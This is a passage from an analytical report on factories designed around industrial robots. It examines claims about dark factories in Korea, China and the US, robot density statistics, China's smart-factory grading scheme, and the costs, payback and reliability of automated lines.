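Samsung set up a robotics team for its chip factories in 2026, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects maintenance to be its first target. According to 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, from the Korean newspaper ETNews, Samsung plans to test the technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. People also still supply parts and run the building's facilities. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that the three memory-chip makers are working on a common way to charge mobile robots.

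At TSMC, warehouse staff outside the cleanroom used to unpack raw wafers and put them on a conveyor by hand. Automating that step took 21 months.

Samsung's figures for chip packaging show larger gains. Tsai and Lin report in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency* that an unmanned line cut manufacturing staff by 85% and equipment failures by 90%, while overall equipment efficiency about doubled. Overall equipment efficiency is normally a machine's good output as a share of what it could make at full speed with no stops or defects. It cannot exceed 100%, so if it doubled, the old line was running at 50% or less, and some of the gain may have come from fixing a line that performed badly. The staff figure may also leave out the engineers who keep the new line running. Samsung aims to run its packaging plants without manual labour by 2030.

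### China's dark factories

Chinese companies and state media use the term "dark factory" loosely. The main accounts are Lam's reporting for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress; *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS; and *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| Plant | Product | Automation | Reported gain | Source |
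|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Up to 10 million phones a year | "100% of the key processes", on 11 lines | None | Lam, quoting Xiaomi's chief executive |
| Changan, Chongqing | A car every 60 seconds | More than 2,000 robots and driverless vehicles | 20% lower cost than "traditional methods" | Grant-Chapman and colleagues |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Machined parts | Delivery, loading and cutting, in a workshop that can run 24 hours a day | 50% higher production efficiency | 武 and 洪, quoting a workshop head |
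| Gree, Zhuhai | Home appliances | A "lights-out" plant on a new wireless network | 86% higher production efficiency | Lam |

Lam writes that Xiaomi's plant runs around the clock "without any human presence". The chief executive, Lei Jun, made a narrower claim that covers only "key" processes, and Xiaomi decides which processes those are. They may not include loading parts, repairing machines or reworking faulty phones.

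The output figures do not fit together either. Asia Business Daily reports that the plant finishes a phone every second. At that rate it would reach its annual capacity in

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

Either one phone a second is a peak speed, or the plant runs for far fewer hours than "around the clock" suggests. Output per worker can't be calculated from either number without a headcount. The plant also assembles phones from finished screens, cameras, chips and batteries, so other companies do much of the labour.

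Another risk is that a highly automated plant may not be able to adjust when its products change. In 1984 Apple opened a plant in California where machines did more than 90% of the assembly of the Macintosh computer. It closed in 1992. Jim Smith, a consultant who had argued against the plan, told Assembly magazine that the components kept getting smaller and the plant could not adjust. Xiaomi's machines may be far more adaptable, and the company says it wrote its own production software. But phone designs change quickly, and Xiaomi's plant, which opened in 2024, has been through few changes of model.

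Changan's rate of a car a minute is what General Motors planned for Hamtramck in 1985. Speed alone does not show how many people a plant needs. Grant-Chapman and colleagues say only that the Changan factory could "theoretically" run without human labour, and do not give its number of workers.

The meaning of the 20% depends on what "cost" includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car costs $15,000 to make, of which $12,000 is for materials and bought parts and $3,000 is for the plant's own work. Saving 20% on the whole car would mean saving $3,000, the entire cost of the plant's work, unless the parts also became cheaper. Saving 20% on the plant's work alone would mean saving $600, or 4% of the cost of the car, which is much easier to believe. Even then, robots would account for only part of the difference, because a plant that opened in 2024 has newer machines and probably newer models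 than the "traditional" ones. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate their robot purchases, because they can get subsidies for them.

The Shenyang case is the clearest of the four. Xinhua's reporters visited at ten at night and saw almost nobody while driverless vehicles delivered metal parts to more than ten large machine tools, which robot arms loaded. The company has converted three workshops into dark workshops like this, but Xinhua's account does not cover how it assembles its finished machines. Some people must still go into the workshops, since the company advertises software that detects fires and people smoking there.

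The workshop head said that one person used to mind one or two machines and load them by hand, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50%. If that meant output per worker, it would be surprisingly low for a workshop that has almost no workers at night. It could instead mean output per machine. A workshop that went from two eight-hour shifts to running around the clock would make

$$\frac{24}{16} = 1.5$$

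times as much with the same machines, even if no cut got any faster. The article does not give the old hours, so this is a guess, but it would be a real gain. Expensive machines would earn money for eight more hours a day.

Machining suits running with few people because the cutting takes a long time, the robot's job is short, and a clamp holds the part still while the machine cuts. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing cases are in high-volume, low-variety work, such as a cell that makes one part for weeks.

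Xinhua's other example is an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean around two giant grinding mills, while operators run the whole process from a control room 2 km away. The plant has few or no people on the floor, but it still needs the operators' labour. They are safer in the control room, and there may be fewer of them.

Gree's 86% is the least well-supported figure. Lam gives no baseline for it, and Gree's partners on the project, Huawei and the network operator China Unicom, sell the kind of wireless equipment and service that the plant helps to advertise.

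### Tesla's unboxed process

Changan's plant, like most car plants, welds the whole body, paints it, and then installs the seats, dashboard and wiring through the door openings. Leaning in and twisting around is much harder for a robot arm than for a worker, which is one reason final assembly is still the most manual part of a car plant.

In March 2023, Tesla presented investors with an alternative it calls the unboxed process. The factory builds the front, rear, sides and floor of the car as separate sections and paints only the panels that need it. It installs the seats on the floor section while it is still open from above. Several teams or robots can work at the same time without getting in each other's way, and the factory joins the sections once, near the end. Like the modules of Philips' shaver, each section can have its own line.

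The process requires more precision at the final joint. Small errors in each section add up, as they did with the pin and the hole, but here the parts are several metres long and already have their paint and trim. If two sections do not fit, the factory has to rework nearly finished parts.

Tesla estimated that the process would shrink the factory's floor space by more than 40%, and that its next generation of cars could cost half as much to build as the Model 3 and Model Y. The cost estimate covers much more than the assembly method. The first car Tesla chose for the process, the Cybercab, has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so it would be cheaper to make on any line. Tesla scheduled production in Texas for 2026. Early output will be a poor guide to the method, because Tesla is starting a new car and a new process together, as it did with the Model 3.

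Ford plans something similar in Louisville, Kentucky, where it intends to build an electric pickup from three large sections starting in 2027. The company said in August 2025 that assembly could be up to 40% faster than for the vehicles the plant was making then. After bringing some work in from suppliers and using part of the time saved for automation, Ford expects the line to be 15% faster.

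## How common are factories designed around robots?

There are no official statistics on factories designed around robots, so every estimate of how common they are is indirect. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts robots, the Chinese government grades "smart" factories, and consultancies survey managers about their plans. None of these sources distinguishes factories laid out for robots from those that installed robot arms at workers' old benches.

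### Five million robots

The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed 603,000 new robots that year, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The United States came next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together, these five countries installed about 80% of the new robots.

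The installation figures come from robot suppliers, but the number of robots in use is an estimate. The IFR assumes that a robot works for about 12 years, so one that a factory stopped using after three years is still counted. Popa also points out that the IFR represents robot makers, so its forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 calls for more caution than its sales figures.

Most robots go to a few industries. Müller gives the world split for 2024:

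| Customer industry | Share of new robots, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Electronics | 24% |
| Cars and car parts | 23% |
| Metal and machinery | 16% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 5% |
| Food and drink | 4% |
| All others | 14% |
| Unknown | 14% |

China's pattern in 2025 was similar. Electronics firms there installed 96,400 robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the country's total. Installations fell by 37% in food factories, after rising by 86% the year before, and by 92% in textiles. Swings this large suggest a few big orders rather than steady adoption. The difficulty of handling soft products may also have contributed, although the figures don't show why firms bought fewer robots.

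The IFR does not count warehouse vehicles as industrial robots, so its total excludes some of the best examples of robot-first design. It also excludes machine tools, which do most of the work in unattended machining workshops, and probably the ceiling vehicles in chip plants.

### Robot density and China's revision

Robot density adjusts the stock for the size of a country's industry:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{industrial robots in use}}{\text{manufacturing employees}} \times 10{,}000.$$

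The world average for 2024 is 132 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 76. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,220 per 10,000, or about one for every eight.

Robot density depends on the count of employees, and for years the count used for China was far too low, which made its density look too high. Liu (2025), in *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*, gave the IFR's 2023 figure of 470, which put China ahead of Germany and Japan. Müller then gave 567 for 2024, the third highest in the world. In April 2026 the IFR cut the 2024 figure to 166, and China dropped to 22nd. The federation had switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

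The number of robots stayed the same, at about 2.03 million. Dividing it by each density gives the workforce that the IFR must have used:

$$\frac{2{,}027{,}190}{567} \times 10{,}000 \approx 35.8 \text{ million}, \qquad \frac{2{,}027{,}190}{166} \times 10{,}000 \approx 122 \text{ million}.$$

*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, had already identified the source of the smaller number. China's statistical yearbook lists 35.8 million manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies and rural ones. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. The post estimated a density of 167 using the 105 million figure.

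That is almost exactly the IFR's new figure, but the match is partly coincidental. The estimate of 167 was for 2023. By 2024 China had about 15% more robots, so 105 million employees would give a density of about 193. The IFR's total of 122 million is much closer to the census total that includes the self-employed. If the IFR does include them, its new figure slightly understates how automated China's factories are, since self-employed people seldom buy robots.

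| | Density for 2024, first version | Density for 2024, revised |
|---|---|---|
| China | 567 | 166 |
| Asia | 204 | 131 |
| Europe | 148 | 148 |
| Americas | 131 | 131 |
| World | 177 | 132 |

Müller's report gives the first version of the robot density figures, and IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026) gives the regional revisions. The revisions moved Asia from well ahead of Europe to behind it, although Asia's number of robots did not fall. Germany now ranks third, with 449 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Japan fourth with 446, and the United States eighth with 307. China still installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, but it has a much larger workforce. Some recent articles still use outdated figures. Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories* (2026) gives 392 for China and attributes it to the 2025 IFR report, which gave 567.

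Even an accurate robot density doesn't show whether a plant was designed around robots. Philips planned more than 200 robots for its Drachten site, which has 1,500 employees. That is about 1,330 robots per 10,000 employees, barely above the South Korean average, because the site also houses research staff. A conventional car plant with a large welding shop could easily have a higher density.

### China's graded factories

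China's smart-factory scheme looks like a more promising basis for a count, since it grades individual plants. The industry ministry and five other departments launched the four-tier scheme in 2024. The numbers below are from Yicai Global's *China Expands List of Flagship Smart Factories in Industrial AI Drive* (20 November 2026), and the requirements are from the government's criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025).

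| Tier | Plants | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Over 60,000 | Collect core data in real time; automate key production steps; beat the provincial average for the industry |
| Advanced | Over 13,000 | Connect production data with business data; simulate line layouts and material routes; be among the province's leaders |
| Excellence | Over 750 | Model the whole factory in software; build cells that can be rearranged; use AI in at least 20% of "scenarios" |
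| Leading | 49 | Use AI in at least 60% of scenarios; achieve world-leading results; explore new ways of manufacturing |

A scenario is a use such as automatic inspection or production scheduling. No tier sets a minimum number of robots or a maximum number of workers, or requires any hours without staff. The criteria mention unstaffed work only once, in the top tier, in reference to finance, marketing, customer service and supply-chain management. The 21 suggested performance indicators include labour productivity and defect rates but not the number of people on the factory floor.

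Some requirements concern layout, and some plants have changed theirs. *智能工厂发展报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026), a report by a state research institute, describes how the carmaker Wuling split its assembly line into separate "islands" that can build eight models. The appliance maker Haier replaced one long line with modular lines and cells for 113 types of water heater. Both firms wanted to make a greater variety of products, which is a different aim from letting simple robots do the work. The report does not give the number of workers before and after the changes.

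Most of the plants' projects are less drastic. The academy counted nearly 5,000 projects at some 500 excellence-level plants, 62% of them in production or production management. Typical projects in this group included automatic inspection, warehouse management and scheduling, all of which a firm can add to a building laid out for people.

The rapid growth in the count also suggests that officials are mostly recognizing existing plants. TMTPost's *中国已构建四级智能工厂体系* reported 35,000 basic-level plants in June 2026, so the total rose by more than 25,000 in under six months. The academy had given the same 35,000 in January, so the ministry may update its figures in batches, and the rise may have taken up to ten months. Even that is too short to rebuild so many factories.

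The top tier grew from 15 plants to 49 in November. Xinhua's *China adds 34 factories to flagship smart factory list* (2026) calls it a "cultivation list", meaning the plants are candidates that the government will support. The additions include Xiaomi's car factory and the shipbuilder Hudong-Zhonghua. Shipyards build a few huge, complicated products a year with much manual welding and fitting, so being on the list does not mean that a plant is a dark factory.

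China has about half a million industrial firms large enough to apply to the scheme. The top two tiers together include about 800 plants, or roughly one for every 600 firms.

### Plants with any robots at all

Factories designed around robots can be no more common than factories that use robots. Müller says only that the share of companies using robots "is still rather small", and attributes this to a shortage of engineering skills, especially at smaller firms.

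A US Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018 found that about 2% of American firms and fewer than one in ten manufacturers used robots. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 7% of European firms with at least ten employees used industrial or service robots in 2018. The share was about one in six among manufacturers, and 25% among firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 5% among those with fewer than 50.

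The world's robot stock has more than doubled since then. The share of firms with robots has probably grown more slowly, because firms that already have robots also buy more of them. These surveys count a small workshop the same as a car company, and the share of manufacturing workers whose employer has robots is much higher than the share of firms that have them. But a firm counts as a user even if it has only one palletizing arm at the end of a packing line, so the share of plants designed around robots must be far below any of these percentages.

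### The 60% forecast

Articles about dark factories often cite a much higher number. Open Magazine writes that the consultancy Gartner expects 60% of manufacturers worldwide to adopt "some form of this model" by 2026. The article then immediately defines a dark factory as one with no human presence on the production floor.

Gartner's forecast was narrower than the retold version, which changed "processes" to "factories" and moved the deadline by a year. Dassault Systèmes' *Lights-Out Production will be a Reality by 2025*, a page on which the software company promotes Gartner's report, says that 60% of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes by 2025. A process might be a machining cell that runs overnight or a machine that packs boxes unattended. A company with ten plants and 50 processes in each would meet Gartner's condition with three lights-out processes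 out of 500, or 0.6%, while people worked in all ten plants.

Gartner's later surveys suggest that managers still saw extensive automation as a future development. Gartner (2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 128 manufacturing and supply-chain leaders. The analyst Simon Jacobson says there that the leaders "picture a near future" in which machines help with most tasks, but that most companies' ways of operating are not keeping pace. Two-thirds of the organizations were not pursuing an aggressive redesign of their manufacturing, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Manufacturing Industry Needs Reset on Advanced Automation*. The remaining third is a poor estimate of the share of plants designed around robots, since a manager may describe new software or a reorganized supply chain as a redesign. Gartner also sells companies advice on how to change, so it has an interest in finding that too few are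 changing.

In its newest forecast, Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the new warehouses built in developed markets will be "human-optional" by 2030. This forecast could easily be distorted in the same way. It covers only new buildings in richer countries, and a human-optional warehouse may still have people in it.

### A rough estimate

The robot stock gives a crude ceiling on the number of whole plants designed around robots. Drachten had 128 robot arms in 2012, and GM's Hamtramck plant opened with about 260, so let a whole robot-first plant have at least 100. If every industrial robot in the world were in such a plant, there would be

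$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{100} = 50{,}000$$

of them. The revised world density implies about 353 million manufacturing employees. Even if the average factory had 100 workers, which is more than twice the American average, there would be 3.5 million factories. Robot-first plants could then be at most

$$\frac{50{,}000}{3{,}500{,}000} \approx 1.4\%$$

of the total.

The real share must be much lower, because many robots weld car bodies or load machines in plants where people do most of the other work. If one robot in ten is in a plant designed around robots, there are about 5,000 such plants, or 0.14% of factories. Counting only automated chip plants and the few other well-documented cases might give several hundred, or about 0.01%. A reasonable guess is therefore around one factory in a thousand, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

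The estimate leaves out plants with fewer than 100 robots, such as a small machine shop that runs unattended at night. Nobody knows how many of these smaller plants there are. The estimate also understates the economic importance of robot-first plants, because they tend to be large. If the 5,000 plants employed 500 people each, they would have 0.7% of the world's manufacturing workers and probably a larger share of its manufacturing output.

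Robot-first sections of ordinary factories, such as carmakers' welding shops, are far more common than whole plants.

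## What does robot-first design cost, and when does it pay?

Welding shops suit robots partly because carmakers weld hundreds of thousands of similar bodies, which spreads the cost of setting up the line. Most of that cost goes to systems integration for one specific job, so a robot-first line pays off only if it can repeat that job for enough hours a year over enough years.

### What the money buys

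Industrial robots have become fairly cheap. Factories' yearly spending on them reached a record $16.7 billion, probably in 2024, according to the IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). The IFR (2026) later reported that installations rose by 11% to more than 600,000 in 2025, which implies about 540,000 in 2024 and an average price of about $31,000.

Estimates of integration costs depend on how much the installation includes. *Models Matter* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle parts by touch, adds only a third to the price of an arm for mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables, but notes that factories usually also need cameras, custom tools and a cell. The trade publication The Robot Report, citing BCG, advises firms to budget at least three times the robot's price in total, or $195,000 for a $65,000 robot. The total may be four or five times the price if they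 also need conveyors or other machinery. In *Time and Money*, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman puts integration alone at four to six times the price of the arm, for a total of five to seven times.

Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), in *The State of Industrial Robotics*, interviewed nine robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large robot maker told them that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. Such figures are rules of thumb, mostly from firms that sell robots or advice. If integration costs four times as much as a $31,000 arm, the working station costs $155,000, and halving the arm's price would cut the total by only 10%.

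In September 2026 Toyota told investors that automating its own factories and those of its group companies and major suppliers might take around 400,000 robots and 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year from 2028, according to KSL's *Toyota estimates factory automation could cost $6.4 billion per year from 2028*. Toyota did not commit to the spending or say how long it would last. Spending at that rate would come to $80,000 per robot over five years or $160,000 over ten, about 2.6 or 5.2 times the average robot price. This is only a rough check, since the plan includes humanoid robots and automated logistics.

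Integration stays expensive partly because so much of it is trial and error. Manufacturers told Sanneman and colleagues that they spend a long time adjusting each new line with the integrator until it works, and have to call the integrator back for small changes. Some could not find enough integrators. One electronics manufacturer decided to do the work itself, and accepted early mistakes and slow progress so that it could learn how.

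Fitting robots into an existing building also brings unexpected problems. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project where the site changed after the engineers had designed the system, and they found a pole blocking the robot's path.

Redesigning the product takes engineering time and often new moulds. It costs least before production starts. The consultancy Roland Berger warns in *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) that firms leaving it until later face high investment or have to keep doing the work by hand.

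Running costs are mostly people and spare parts. The largest is usually the wages of the technicians who clear jams and repair the cells, so a firm that counts only the workers it removes will overstate its savings. The robot maker Standard Bots, in *How much do robots cost*, estimates that software updates and remote support cost 10 to 15% of the robot's price each year. The arm in *Models Matter* uses 200 watts of electricity, which costs 4 cents an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

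### A converted line and a new one

The simplest test of an investment is its payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the cost:

$$\text{payback in years} = \frac{\text{total outlay}}{\text{yearly savings} - \text{yearly running costs}}.$$

Whether robot-first design pays depends heavily on the cost of labour. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, assumes a worker's full cost is $30 an hour. The website Live in the Future uses official American earnings data to estimate nearly $50 for the average manufacturing employee, including benefits. The examples below use $40, or $80,000 a year for one person on one shift, and $100,000 a year for a technician. All the other figures are invented, including the assumption that integration costs four times the price of the robots.

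Both examples start from a hand-assembly line that runs two shifts, with ten people on each shift making 1,000 shavers an hour. In the first, the firm converts its existing line. Eight robots replace seven of the ten people on each shift, and the firm adds a technician. The line stops for four weeks, or 320 working hours, and the firm loses $1 on every shaver it doesn't make.

In the second case, the firm needs another line anyway and designs it around 12 robots, with one technician and one worker on each shift. A new hand-assembly line and the space for it would have cost $900,000, so only the extra cost of the robot line counts.

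| | Converted line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at $30,000 each | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Integration | $960,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Product and process redesign | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Building work | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Output lost during conversion | $320,000 | $0 |
| Hand-assembly line no longer needed | $0 | −$900,000 |
| **Total outlay** | **$2,000,000** | **$1,800,000** |
| Wages saved per year | $1,120,000 | $1,440,000 |
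| Technicians per year | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Maintenance per year | −$60,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Net saving per year** | **$860,000** | **$1,150,000** |
| **Payback** | **2.3 years** | **1.6 years** |

Both results fall within the 12 to 30 months that LANPDT gives for most justified robot cells. The new line pays back sooner even though it has more robots, because the firm loses no output and would have had to buy a line anyway. If the firm already had enough working hand-assembly lines, it would have to count the full $2.7 million, and payback would take 2.3 years. Paul David made the same point about serviceable steam-powered mills. It also helps explain why fully automated plants are generally more practical on new sites, as Atkinson (2026) argues in *What do dark factories mean for the energy transition?*.

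Delays can easily worsen the first result. If the converted line took 16 weeks instead of four to reach full output, and made nothing in the meantime, the outlay would rise to almost $3 million and the payback period to 3.4 years.

The next table shows the converted line at different labour costs and numbers of shifts. Technicians' pay changes in proportion to workers' pay, and a line with more shifts loses more output while it is down.

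| Labour cost per hour | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 33 years | 12 years | 7.6 years |
| $20 | 11 years | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| $40 | 4.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |

Where labour costs $10 an hour, the conversion is a hopeless investment on one shift and a poor one on three, which helps explain why so much sewing and wiring work stays in low-wage countries. The real gap in returns with high-wage countries is probably smaller than this suggests, because integration is largely skilled labour and should also cost less where wages are low.

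Extra shifts help by spreading the same cost over more hours, but only if the firm can sell the additional output. LANPDT advises treating a calculation as optimistic if it depends on running three shifts at a plant that does not already do so.

The case for drop-in machines depends just as much on hours of use. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) describes Agility's cost model for its next humanoid, which comes to roughly $400,000 over five years. That is $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. The robot therefore beats the $30-an-hour worker Agility assumes only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year and does as much in an hour as a person. According to The Robot Report, the set-up fee is $20,000 on a robot that costs about $200,000. The buyer avoids most of the integration but pays far more for the machine.

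Production volume matters separately from wages. At full output the new line makes 4 million shavers a year and saves 31 cents of labour on each one, after paying for technicians. If the firm can move its staff to other work when the line is idle, the payback for a volume of $V$ shavers a year is

$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000}{0.31V - 90{,}000}.$$

The payback period is 3.4 years at 2 million shavers a year and 8.2 years at 1 million. Below about 290,000 a year, maintenance alone costs more than the line saves, so the firm never recovers its investment. Hand assembly has no such minimum volume, because a firm can employ fewer people when orders fall. One consumer-goods manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that automating production made sense only for large numbers of items, because lines take so long to integrate and bring to full production.

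### Why the last workers matter

In the examples, each worker removed saves the same amount, but removing the last few may save more, because a small crew needs most of the facilities that a large one does. Suppose that keeping the building ready for people at night costs $150,000 a year, however many work there. Removing the tenth worker saves $80,000 a year. Removing the last one, a technician, saves $250,000, including the $150,000 for the building.

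In their model, Fang and colleagues assume a threshold of 90 to 98% of tasks for this jump. They chose plausible values for each industry and describe them as order-of-magnitude estimates that still need testing.

In Fang and colleagues' own example, assembling a phone takes about 75 steps, and robots that could do 92% of them would leave about six. They expect a small technical crew to do those, so the factory would no longer need thousands of workers but would still need lighting for the crew.

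Light and heat are also a small part of the jump. EIA's *End uses of fuel consumption, 2022* (2025), a survey by the US government's energy statistics agency, shows that heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting use about 15% of American factories' electricity, and about 8% of their energy from all the sources in the survey. Some of the air conditioning protects machines and products, so it would stay on in an empty plant. Atkinson also doubts that energy savings are the main reason to build dark factories, and instead emphasizes getting more output from expensive equipment.

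This suggests that a firm can get most of the benefit without removing all the workers from the building. If a line can run unattended at night, the firm gets a third shift from equipment it has already bought, even if 50 people work there during the day. Roland Berger reports that the engine maker MTU has an automated process for making airfoils, the curved blades inside a jet engine, that can run by itself for up to 66 hours, long enough to cover a weekend.

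Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, offer another reason why savings might come in jumps. In their economic model, a product's quality depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has automated, and automating several at once may pay when automating any one alone would not. The same mechanism could also delay automation of the last few tasks, because a worker who can concentrate on them is harder for a machine to beat.

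### How often the line stops

Whether a line can run without a technician depends on how often it needs help. A line of 50 stations completes 60.5% of its cycles without a stop if each station is 99% reliable, and 99.5% if each is 99.99% reliable, according to the formula from Fang and colleagues.

Even the better figure does not mean that the line runs 99.5% of the time, because each stop can last for many cycles. Suppose that each cycle takes ten seconds and an average repair takes ten minutes, or 60 cycles. In 10,000 working cycles, each of the 50 stations fails about once, and the 50 repairs take 3,000 cycles. The line therefore runs for only

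$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 3{,}000} \approx 77\%$$

of the time. This is a simple case of a formula by the engineer John Buzacott for lines whose machines stand directly one after another, which MIT's *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9* introduces. Halving the repair time would help exactly as much as halving the number of failures.

Hewlett-Packard planned a printer line like this in the 1990s, with 100 steps and almost no space for unfinished printers to wait between them. According to *Manufacturing Systems Overview* (Gershwin, 2018), the company estimated each machine's efficiency at about 99% and expected to make about 370,000 printers a month. If 99% efficiency meant that each machine would run 99% of the time on its own, a line of 100 would run only about half the time. Hewlett-Packard later used mathematical models to improve the design.

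The usual remedy is a buffer, a rack or stretch of conveyor between two stations where half-finished products can wait. If a station stops, the ones after it can work through the waiting products, and the ones before it can keep going until the buffer is full. Suppose that the firm divides the 50-station line into five sections of ten, with a buffer between each pair. In 10,000 working cycles, each section loses only 600 to its own repairs. If the buffers were so large that no section ever had to wait for another, the line would run at

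$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}600} \approx 94\%$$

of full speed, almost a quarter more output from the same robots. A buffer has to hold 60 shavers to cover one average repair, and sometimes it will still run empty or fill up. The real figure would be between 77% and 94%.

Gershwin (2010), in *Transfer Lines*, calculates that a line of 20 machines with room for ten items in each buffer has about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ possible states, so engineers have to approximate its output. Larger buffers always raise output, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), but the firm pays for the space and the stock, and each product spends longer in the line. In a robot line, the buffer must also hold each product in a known position so that the next arm can find it.

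Buffers reduce the output lost to each stop but not the number of stops. The 50-station line still needs help about every 33 minutes, so somebody has to be there. The line performs 144,000 operations in an eight-hour night, and to have a 90% chance of finishing them without a stop, its stations could fail no more than about once in 1.4 million operations. A machining cell with five stations and a ten-minute cycle performs only 240 operations in the same night, so it could fail about once in 2,300 operations and have the same chance. This is why machining shops can run unattended with ordinary equipment, while assembly lines generally cannot.

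This calculation also shows a weakness in the model by Fang and colleagues. They define reliability as the chance of getting through a whole shift without help, but use it in their calculations as the chance of success in a single operation. The two differ greatly for the 50-station line, where 99.99% reliability per operation still means about 14 stops in an eight-hour night.

### When the product changes

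The main objection to robot-first plants is that the product may change before the plant has paid for itself, for example after one year when payback takes 2.3. Falling demand can cause the same problem, as Kroger found with its automated grocery centres. A specialized plant can also lose value before it works, as Tesla's Model 3 line did when engineers had to remove equipment they had just installed.

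Even small product changes can disrupt an automated line. The consumer-goods manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that a new object on the line often means completely redesigning the cells around a new gripper, and that one of its camera systems failed when the parts changed slightly. Fang and colleagues write that each new phone model takes four to eight weeks of reconfiguring, programming and testing. For a phone that changes every year, that is up to 15% of the line's potential production time.

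Defenders of redesign reply that robots are reprogrammable and that firms can build lines from modular cells, which they can move, copy or replace one at a time. This is right in principle, but the value of modular design depends on how much of the integration a firm can reuse. If integration costs four times as much as the robots, reusing every robot saves only a fifth of the cost of the cells. A carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that when it takes a line down, throwing away all the robots is often cheaper than reusing them.

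If the firm has to rebuild the converted line when the product changes and can reuse nothing, the product has to last 28 months for the line to break even. Reusing the eight robots at full value cuts this to about 25 months. Also reusing half the integration work, such as the safety equipment, frames, controls and standard parts of the program, cuts it to 18 months, so most of the reduction comes from the integration work.

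Firms can raise that share by standardizing. The electronics manufacturer that took integration in-house was standardizing the hardware in its cells so that it could share solutions between cells, lines and factories. Roland Berger suggests that firms with low volumes build several products on a shared platform. The common parts then reach volumes that justify automation, and the line that makes them can keep running after any one product is discontinued. For instance, a shaver company could automate production of the motor and gearbox and have people assemble the outer shells, which change each year.

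Easier programming has helped less than one might expect. The carmaker said that some new robots that anyone can program were not yet speeding up integration, because the arms were not robust enough for a car plant. Those interviews are from around 2020, and both arms and software have improved since, but easier programming still does not remove the need to build grippers and fixtures.

The carmaker also said that flexibility is hard to include in a profitability calculation because nobody agrees on how to measure it. The example allows a rough estimate. If the product changes, reusing half of the integration is worth $480,000 to the firm, so modular cells that cost an extra $200,000 are worth buying when the chance of a change is above about 42%. For a phone that chance is close to 100%, but for an axle it may be low enough that the rigid line is the better investment.

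## What happens to productivity when firms adopt robots?

Firms that adopt robots usually produce more per worker afterward. Studies of French and Spanish manufacturers imply gains of roughly 4 to 14% within a few years. Total factor productivity rises much less, because most of the gain in output per worker comes from giving each worker more machinery. These studies record which firms bought robots but rarely how they arranged their factories, so the averages combine factories designed around robots with those that added robots to an existing layout.

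### Better firms buy robots

Firms that buy robots tend to be large. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that only 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015, but that those firms employed 20% of the country's manufacturing workers. Within narrowly defined industries, 13% of the firms in the top 1% by sales bought robots, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth.

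Suppose output grows by 25% at a firm that buys robots and by 5% at its competitors. If the firm bought the robots because it had just won a big order, it might have grown by 15% without them, and the robots would explain only 10 of the 20 percentage points between the firm and its competitors. Economists call this the selection problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms that adopted robots with other firms in the same industry and local labour market, controlling for each firm's size and output per worker in 2010. This accounts for differences that show up in those figures, but not for a big order that leads a firm both to buy robots and to grow. The researchers acknowledge that firms with better growth prospects may be more likely to adopt robots.

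Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used a longer record, a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. They compared each firm before and after it adopted robots. They also estimated each firm's chance of adopting from its sales, growth, exports, research spending and similar data, and gave more weight to non-adopters with a higher chance. A non-adopter with an 80% chance counts five times, and one with a 10% chance about 1.1 times.

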